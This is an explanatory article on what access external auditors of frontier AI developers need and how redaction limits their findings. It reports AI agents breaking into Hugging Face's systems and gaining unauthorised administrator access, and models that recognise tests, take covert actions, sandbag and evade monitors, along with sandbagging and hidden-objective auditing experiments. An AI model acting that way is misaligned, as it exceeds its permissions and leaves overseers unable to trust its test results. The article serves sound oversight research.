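# Access Standards for External AI Auditors and Limits on Redaction

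## What an external AI audit is and where information can be lost

In an external AI audit, a person or organisation outside an AI company examines the company's claims, systems or practices and reports a conclusion. The idea comes from older fields such as accounting, where an outsider inspects a company's books and gives an opinion that investors can use without seeing the books. In AI, the claims mostly concern safety and security, such as that a model will not help a user build a weapon or that a thief could not easily copy it. The companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and they keep most of the evidence for such claims private.

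People in the field use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "verification" loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups them all under "third-party assessment". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of models, or of the organisations that run them. A frontier AI audit does both, with deep, secure access to non-public information. Someone who tests a chatbot through its public website may learn a good deal about it, but has not audited the company in this sense.

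Four parties matter in an external AI audit. The developer builds the model and holds nearly all the evidence. The auditor examines that evidence and reports on it. The regulator is a public authority that writes or enforces the rules and can sometimes demand material that the developer would never publish. The public, which includes users, business customers, investors, insurers and independent researchers, depends on what the others release.

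A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training shapes, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during training. Training produces a series of checkpoints, and a test result from one may not hold for the next. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any public release. A system card (some companies say "model card") is a document in which the developer describes a model's behaviour, risks and test results.

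### Self-assessments and tests of a single model

Developers already test their own models at length, with better access than any outsider has, but they also choose what to report, which weakens the resulting documents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, conceding this point. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, he wrote, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

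Brundage and colleagues trace the problem to two causes. Staff who work closely together may fail to imagine how their system could go wrong, and may keep their doubts to themselves. The company also profits from an early release and judges whether its own precautions are good enough, which can pressure safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. As evidence that outsiders help, the paper cites pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then fixed. Because these were government bodies testing models, the cases support outside scrutiny in general but are weaker evidence for private auditors who examine a whole company.

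A test of one model, even by an outsider, leaves out most of what can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole organisation by one of its parts. A model can pass every test and still be stored on a poorly secured server. Its developer may also use a different version internally, with fewer safeguards, that people testing only the public products cannot examine. A change to the model or to the software around it can also make a sound finding misleading within days or weeks.

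The model may also behave differently under examination. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) describes an August 2026 experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the tasks constant and changed only who appeared to be giving them. When that person seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average. But older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, so a tester is less likely to notice the shift.

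### The chain from company to public

Information must pass through four stages for an audit to add to public knowledge: what the company holds, what it shows the auditor, what the auditor may report, and what regulators and the public receive. Information can be lost at any stage.

A hypothetical company tests how often its model, working as an agent, does something its instructions forbid. Staff run the test 200 times and record 12 failures, a rate of 6%. They show the auditor 150 of the runs, which contain 3 failures, so the auditor writes that the model failed in 2% of runs. Before publication, the company redacts that figure as commercially sensitive, and the public reads that failures are "rare".

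No one in this example has told an outright lie. The 50 missing runs contain 9 failures, a rate of 18%, but the staff may have had an innocent reason for leaving them out. Perhaps the runs came from an earlier checkpoint and the staff thought them out of date. The auditor cannot judge that reason without knowing that the runs exist, and nothing in the other 150 runs shows that they do.

Calculating a confidence interval does not help the auditor much either. For 3 failures in 150 runs, the usual 95% interval is about 0.4% to 5.7%, which excludes the 6% failure rate in the company's own records because the interval accounts for chance but not for how the runs were selected. If the auditor had drawn 150 runs at random from the complete list of 200, the probability of finding 3 or fewer failures would have been about 1 in 4,000. Auditors are therefore protected by seeing the full list and choosing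 the runs themselves.

The gap could determine whether the model is released. Suppose the company's safety policy forbids release if the failure rate is above 5%. The model's rate is above that limit in the full record but not in the auditor's sample. A reader told only that failures are "rare" cannot compare the rate with the limit.

| Link | In the example | How information drops out | What repairs the link |
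|---|---|---|---|
| What the company holds | 200 runs, 12 failures (6%) | Staff never run a test, or keep no log of it | Duties to test and keep records; the auditor's own tests |
| What the company shows the auditor | 150 runs, 3 failures (2%) | Staff select, withhold or swamp | Access rights; samples that the auditor chooses; interviews; attestations |
| What the auditor may report | The company strikes out "2%" | Confidentiality terms, redaction, fear of reprisal | Editorial control; narrow grounds for redaction; safe harbours |
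| What regulators and the public receive | "Rare" | A summary replaces the evidence | Full copies for regulators and boards; published evidence; visible marks where text is missing |

Fixing one link does not recover information lost at another. If the law banned every redaction in the example, the public would read "2%", a third of the recorded rate, under an auditor's name. If the company instead opened all its records but kept its power to redact, the auditor would know the true figure, but the public would still read "rare".

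Information lost at the first link was never recorded, so no right of access can recover it. The auditor can run new tests instead. How thorough those tests can be depends on the type of access to the model, which ranges from sending it questions (black-box) to working with its weights (white-box).

Most disputes about access arise at the second link. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none, and that auditors most need access to people. In the example, one frank conversation with the engineer who ran the tests might have revealed the other 50 runs. An attestation is a formal statement by the company that the auditor may rely on in public. If the company had to attest that the 150 runs were all the runs, it could not leave out the other 50 without making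 a false statement. If the auditor learned of the missing runs but could not get them, the auditor could at least disclose a scope limitation in the report, meaning a restriction that kept the auditor from evidence needed for the conclusion.

Information can be lost at the third link even without redaction, because an auditor who fears a lawsuit or losing a client may soften the text without being asked. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, pay that does not depend on their findings, and protection from retaliation. It would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect certain critical interests, including security, individual privacy and intellectual property.

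At the last step, different readers may receive different versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues propose summarised or redacted reports for outsiders and complete ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This protects secrets while still letting someone with authority see the figure. In the example, though, even the regulator's complete copy would show 2%, because the information was lost at an earlier step.

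*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, rather than begin by checking companies' claims. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, thinks companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. With the evidence published, readers could form their own view and tell a thorough evaluator from a lenient one. Claims such as "failures are rare" support the objection, because nobody can refute them, and someone has to define failures before anyone can count them. The same chain still applies, but the focus moves to its two ends, the evidence that exists and the evidence that readers get. Cotra also accepts limits on publication, and METR's own report described its methods without including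 its prompts or code.

### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including one not yet released, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake*, 2026). OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation on 26 August, and two independent research firms published reports the same day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

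In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the development of AI, the incident and AI's growing part in building its successors. The essay, published on 12 September, committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company for an extended period. They would check that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, dated 18 September, welcomed similar calls from the heads of other companies, linking to posts by Elon Musk, Demis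 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The pledges were strongest on what the auditor sees. On reporting, Anthropic promised evaluators the right to publish but kept a right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Krywko notes that it ruled out redacting a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo thought that including any such reservation in a first proposal meant the effort to ensure safety had already failed. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected decisions about redaction to depend on politics and commerce. Both also worried that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff would find it harder to criticise them. If so, embedding could improve the second link in the chain at some cost to the third.

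Formal commitments followed within weeks, when six companies signed a White House accord in late September that included independent audits. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

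## Access to the model

The three main types of access to a model take their names from software testing, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples).

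Other authors define these categories differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. The paper also counts access to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem before answering, as black-box, although this reasoning is arguably an internal signal. Readers therefore learn little from a company's report that it gave "grey-box access" unless the company lists what the auditor could do.

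### Black-box access

Anyone with an account on a public chatbot has a weak form of black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that query limits may leave the auditor with too few results for sound statistics. Auditors therefore usually want a private connection to the model before its release, with higher query limits.

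With that connection, auditors can run standard sets of questions, give the model long tasks to carry out as an agent, and try to provoke harmful outputs by hand or with automated search. They can also develop an attack on another model with public weights and then try it on the target. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of the time, were developed this way.

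A harmful output is solid evidence that the model can produce it. A refusal is harder to interpret. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. These possibilities carry different risks, because a user who gets around the refusal can obtain the knowledge only if the model has it.

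Auditors can test other versions of the model to separate what it knows from what its safeguards block. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so its answers give a better idea of what the model knows. Switching off the filters on inputs and outputs shows how much of the protection comes from the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites tests of such versions by METR and by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. Auditors still need the ordinary version to find out whether the safeguards work.

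Checkpoints from earlier in training are also useful. Outside tests have often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation organisation that specialises in detecting deception by AI systems, stands to gain from wider access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. An earlier checkpoint may also show a tendency that later training taught the model to conceal.

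An auditor who has the checkpoints still needs to know what to look for. *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that even with perfect access, nobody yet knows how to test correctly for the emergence of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Outsiders can hardly develop a method without seeing training runs, which companies have little reason to open until a method exists. The post proposes starting with tests of intermediate checkpoints alone and adding training data later.

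### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, independently of the others. The chance of no misbehaviour in n queries is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Rate of the behaviour | Chance that 1,000 queries reveal it | Queries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | about 3,000 |
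| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | about 300,000 |

An auditor needs about 3/p queries for a 95% chance of detecting misbehaviour that occurs at a rate of p per query. An auditor who sees no misbehaviour in n queries can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. After 1,000 clean queries, the true rate could still be 1 in 350. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 incidents a day in a product that handles a million queries a day.

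An audit's conclusion also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only on strong evidence. Suppose a rule allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 queries. If the auditor presumes that the model complies, it passes after 1,000 clean queries, even though a model with a failure rate right at the limit would also produce 1,000 clean queries about nine times in ten. If the auditor presumes that the model does not comply, the company needs about 30,000 clean queries to pass. Cen and Alur note that the presumption also changes the company's incentives. A company presumed compliant gains nothing by handing over more evidence, whereas one presumed noncompliant wants the auditor to see enough to be convinced otherwise.

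This arithmetic assumes that p is the same in the test as in real use, but p depends on the queries as well as the model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 questions about one topic, and that topic accounts for 1 in 100 real queries. The overall rate in real use is then 1 in 10,000. If the topic makes up only 1 in 1,000 of the auditor's queries, the rate in the test drops to 1 in 100,000, and 30,000 queries will reveal the problem only 26% of the time. If the topic is missing from the test, no number of queries will reveal the problem. But an auditor who suspects the topic and asks only about it has a 95% chance of finding the problem with about 300 queries. A hint from the company's records about where to look can therefore help more than a hundredfold increase in testing.

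The queries may also not be independent. Thirty thousand queries made by rewording 300 questions a hundred times each may reveal little more than the original 300 would. For reasons like these, Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

### Grey-box access, and models that recognise tests

Auditors who can see output probabilities can avoid much of this sampling. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes" to a question where "yes" would be harmful, they can get that figure from a single query. Probabilities save less sampling for long answers, since the same harmful content could be worded in many ways. Auditors can also use the probabilities to guide an attack, keeping each change to the prompt that makes the harmful answer more likely, but they still learn only about the prompts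 they try.

Written reasoning helps auditors tell why the model did what it did. A model may score poorly because it lacks the ability, refuses the task or fails on purpose, and its reasoning sometimes shows which. The reasoning also helps catch misbehaviour. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a METR result in which monitoring systems caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the model's reasoning, and 52% when they could not.

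Reasoning has also provided much of the evidence that models notice when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), Apollo's chief executive, put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Some models searched the test environment for files with names such as "grader.py", which might show how their work would be scored.

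A model's ability to notice a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI that examined this in o3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it went on to take covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the two edits had opposite effects, they are unlikely to have simply disrupted the model. o3 still took covert actions when it believed it might be in a test, but it did so less often, which made it look considerably safer than it otherwise would have.

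More queries do not correct the error that arises when a model recognises tests and behaves well in them. If a model recognises 90% of tests, a behaviour with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 1 test in 100,000, and the auditor needs ten times as many queries to observe it. If the model recognises every test, the behaviour never appears. The auditor cannot tell from the outputs alone what share of tests the model recognises.

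Written reasoning is not a dependable way to find out either. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned its suspicion only 0.8% of the time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues give further reasons for caution. OpenAI's Astra is better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and at solving tasks without written reasoning. When OpenAI prompted it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without alerting even monitors designed to detect that behaviour. Anthropic has disclosed that a technical error caused it to base rewards partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could have taught the model to write reasoning that looks good.

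### White-box access

Auditors can use activations to look for what the written reasoning omits. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier that learns to detect something, such as deception, from the activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can show only that the model gave similar answers to the conservative and liberal users in the sample. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

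Auditors can also change a model's activations. According to Apollo Research, when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misaligned behaviour increased. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same wherever a company does it internally. This is a modest request, since the company has already built the tool and relied on its results.

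Gradients, which show how a small change in each number would alter the output, make attacks more efficient. The auditor can calculate which changes push the model towards failure instead of trying them blindly. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. Auditors can also apply the method directly to the activations to look for internal states that lead to harm, even if they do not yet know a prompt that produces them.

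Fine-tuning shows what a model could do after a little more training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This matters if the company plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal it. Fine-tuning also gives a better estimate of the most the model can do, because a few examples can often restore an ability that the model merely declines to use.

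The auditor does not need a copy of the weights for any of this. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model while the weights stay on the company's servers, which limits the risk of leaks. Even full white-box access does not reveal how the model was developed or what the company does with it. For example, the weights do not show which risks the staff knew about.

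### Experiments that compare kinds of access

To find out which tools work, researchers train a model to conceal something and ask others to uncover it. In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored, known as reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This showed that auditors can detect a concealed objective, but four teams and one model provide only weak evidence of how much any kind of access contributed, because the teams may have differed in skill or luck. The exercise also included no models without a hidden objective, so it did not test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

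In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) changed the access and included innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team prepared five versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were innocent but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers.

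In the first phase, the blue team could question the models, read transcripts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. After 160 person-hours, it had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. The red team had defeated the black-box methods by training its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so that their mistakes looked natural. Probes worked better, but double negatives caused false positives.

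The second phase allowed fine-tuning and lasted another 80 person-hours. The blue team now found the sandbagger it had missed, but its total rose only to two out of five, the same score it would have got by accusing every model. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the test in question did, however, restore the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the other models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

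The value of fine-tuning therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. To judge how dangerous the model could be, an auditor needs to see its full performance, and fine-tuning can reveal that without settling whether the model was sandbagging. Fine-tuning alone is not enough to establish whether the model or its developer tried to deceive. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons, and that one blue team and ten models, across a trial and a final game, are too few to give reliable detection rates.

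Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger study by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

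With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best results came from black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. One tool had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's side of the conversation (53.2%), and a third supplied the first words of the target's answer (51.6%). Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat.

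White-box tools did worse than these, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the groups trained most thoroughly against confession. Steering the model towards honesty was harmful overall, because models then often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

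One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. When the agent made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue. In tests on two of the models with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one and 14 of 16 on the other.

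These results count against the idea that more access automatically produces better audits, but they do not show that white-box access is useless. The experiment did not include fine-tuning or gradient-based attacks. A stronger agent or a human expert might also make better use of the internal evidence, since in some cases the agent had relevant evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. Behaviours implanted by narrow training may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own, according to the paper.

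### Time and computing resources

Any of these methods can fail if evaluators have too little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can usually apply existing tests and find obvious problems, but cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed. A longer period can delay a release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime.

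Computing resources set a similar limit. If each of the 30,000 queries in the earlier example were a one-hour agent task, finishing within a week would require running about 180 at once, day and night. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that rapidly rising computing costs and the pace of development were straining outside evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, finds that Apollo, METR and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. An agreement that grants deep access for five days, with no allowance for computing, may be less useful than a month of generous black-box access.

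### Is black-box access enough?

The two 2024 papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues call it insufficient, and both can be right. Cen and Alur themselves say that it is not always enough. For example, it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

Cen and Alur begin by asking what an auditor should see first. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so neither is enough to predict how a particular model will behave. Querying the finished model gives evidence about that specific model. Queries also expose few trade secrets and cost relatively little, and an auditor can run the same test on many models, however their developers built them. These advantages help a regulator that has to compare companies or repeat a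 test every month.

The papers differ over how much further an auditor should normally go. Cen and Alur think the auditor should define the question and then ask for whatever extra access the statistics require. Their main example is a New York City law on hiring software, which requires auditors to compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Queries may well be enough for this if the auditor has a realistic set of applicants. Casper and colleagues worry more about rare failures and dormant abilities, where nobody knows which inputs to try, and they want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. They also have reason to suspect companies' preference for black-box audits. They quote Google as saying, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as auditing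 inputs and outputs.

The later o3 experiment has weakened one of Cen and Alur's arguments. They contrast software with human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices during an audit, and write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee does not hold for a model that recognises tests. For frontier models, at least, an auditor needs a way to check for that recognition, and ordinary queries do not provide one.

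The evidence also supports only part of the case for white-box access. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning recovered abilities that prompting had missed, which supports Casper and colleagues on fine-tuning. Their hopes for reading a model's internals have less support so far, because probes raised false alarms and the results in *AuditBench* were mixed. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* needed only inputs and outputs, but they required control over the exact text that enters the model, including the parts that a chat window fills in automatically. An agreement that grants "black-box access" through an ordinary chat interface would rule them out.

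## Access to training data, internal records and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to the material around a model, including training data, source code, documentation, details of how the company uses the model, and the company's own test results. They also count technical help from the developer's staff. Some of this mainly saves time. Fine-tuning a model well takes code and settings that developers refine over weeks or months, and an auditor who receives them can start at once. Other material lets auditors learn things that no test of the model can show, such as whether anyone warned the company about a fault before release.

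### Training data and training logs

A test score is less reliable if the model saw the questions during training, because it may have memorised the answers, which makes it look more capable than it is, or learned what testers want to see, which makes it look safer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had its model, Claude, compare a draft of the company's August 2026 Risk Report with internal records. Claude found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. An outsider who can only question the model can suspect such a leak, but needs the training data to establish which tests it affected.

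Auditors can also search training data for personal data, copyrighted works, instructions for making weapons, or text that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used public datasets. Finding no dangerous material is weaker evidence about a model than finding some, because the model may piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources.

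Training logs show which behaviour the company rewarded. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in artificial environments and a grader scores each attempt. Anthropic (2026) used records of such attempts to investigate why its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. One cause was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its targets were real. Examples of this reasoning appeared in the records but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. An auditor with access only to the finished model could have measured the behaviour but not checked whether training had directly rewarded it.

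In *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, Apollo Research contrasts a fault caused by a single bad set of example answers, which staff can remove, with one caused by a slight pressure spread across hundreds of training environments, which is harder to fix. Staff in a hurry have reason to prefer the first diagnosis, so Apollo wants outsiders to inspect the data themselves.

Apollo also wants auditors to see a log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. Suppose a model's written reasoning shows it planning to cheat, and the team adds training examples with more innocent reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it every time bad reasoning appears may teach the model to hide its plans. The final training data would not show how often this happened or why. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this correction is acceptable, so for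 now auditors could use the log to compare companies but not to pass or fail them.

### Why testing the final model is not enough

A rule that requires tests only before release does not cover models that a company never releases. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July 2026 attack mainly to an internal research prototype that was not intended for release. OpenAI began training it and several similar models in May and June. According to OpenAI's account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

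OpenAI's records also contained warnings. According to METR's chronology, an agent gained administrator access to an internal software server on 26 June. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July and approved the restart of experiments on 7 July. By 11 July, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the decision to restart, an auditor would need access to the incident tickets, the approval and the people who gave it. METR could not judge the decision because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response.

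Anthropic's four incidents expose a different weakness. More tests would not have helped unless someone had also read the test transcripts, which contained the evidence. Two incidents involved models that Anthropic had released or went on to release, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and the others involved an internal research model and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, yet its pre-release audit gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

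Apollo's more speculative argument is that a scheming model can escape detection at the final checkpoint only if it never visibly misbehaves while people can supervise it and its reasoning is too opaque for them to predict what it would do unsupervised. An earlier checkpoint might not yet have both properties. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this and has not seen such a model in practice. It also makes a stronger, practical argument that outsiders can examine a training run while it is under way, so their work need not delay the release.

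Auditors could also work to a different timetable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best, after major updates, and when outside developments could make a model more capable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally during a fixed month, regardless of what they were releasing. The companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission ("rogue deployments"), but could not have made them hard to shut down. That conclusion depended on the companies' monitoring and security as well as the models.

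### Checking whether staff follow the written policies

Auditors ask whether a safeguard would work if staff followed it and whether it does work in practice, since staff may ignore a sensible policy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Equifax, the credit agency that attackers breached in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but it had not patched known vulnerabilities. The paper sorts the evidence that auditors need into four kinds.

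| Kind of information | Examples | A question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Board minutes, safety policies, organisation charts | Did a release go ahead despite unresolved objections? |
| Procedural | Test methods, system documentation, data-filtering records | Would the safeguard work if staff followed the procedure? |
| Operational | Interviews, incident reports, detailed findings from simulated attacks | What do staff do under pressure? |
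| Technical | Weights, code changes, system logs, test results | Is the model that the company released the one it tested? |

An auditor can check that the tested model is the one in use by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of weights. Interpreting board minutes takes more judgement. If a safety framework has never stopped or changed a release, the models may all have been safe, or the staff may not take the framework seriously. Auditors can better judge which explanation is right if the minutes record objections and the replies to them.

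An auditor with less access can still reach a narrower conclusion. METR reviewed OpenAI's plan for testing whether outsiders could fine-tune its open model gpt-oss-120b to dangerous levels. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from documentation alone, so it could recommend improvements to the method but could not confirm the results.

An internal audit team could routinely see most of this material. Such teams are common in banks and listed companies, and they report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check. Professional standards expect them to have unrestricted access to data, records, property and people. In-house auditors already work within the company's security systems, so showing them weights or attack findings is less likely to cause a leak than sending those outside. Gomez and colleagues would still divide the access, with general auditors reading policies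 and personnel records while technical specialists examine weights and security logs in isolated environments.

In-house audits have the same credibility problem as other self-assessments, and a safety engineer who moves to internal audit may have to check controls they designed. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour a permanent internal head of audit who brings in external specialists. The internal team could keep the most sensitive files and answer the specialists' questions about them, but the specialists' conclusions would then be only as reliable as those answers.

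Internal and external reviewers can also see the same material. For its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic gave an internal review team and METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. They could judge whether the public version fairly represented the full report, but they would have needed the company's records to judge whether the full report was accurate to them.

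### How an auditor can tell whether a file is complete

A company can omit relevant records without knowing it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought its models could have reached the internet. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked which periods, models and types of test the scan covered, and whether there were any other incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

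Checking only the material a company offers is not enough. Suppose a company claims that its monitors cover every internal deployment of its models, and gives the auditor a list of 400 deployments. The auditor picks 60 at random and confirms that the model's outputs reach a monitor in each case. By the 3/n rule given earlier, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the listed deployments are unmonitored, which still allows for nearly 20 of them.

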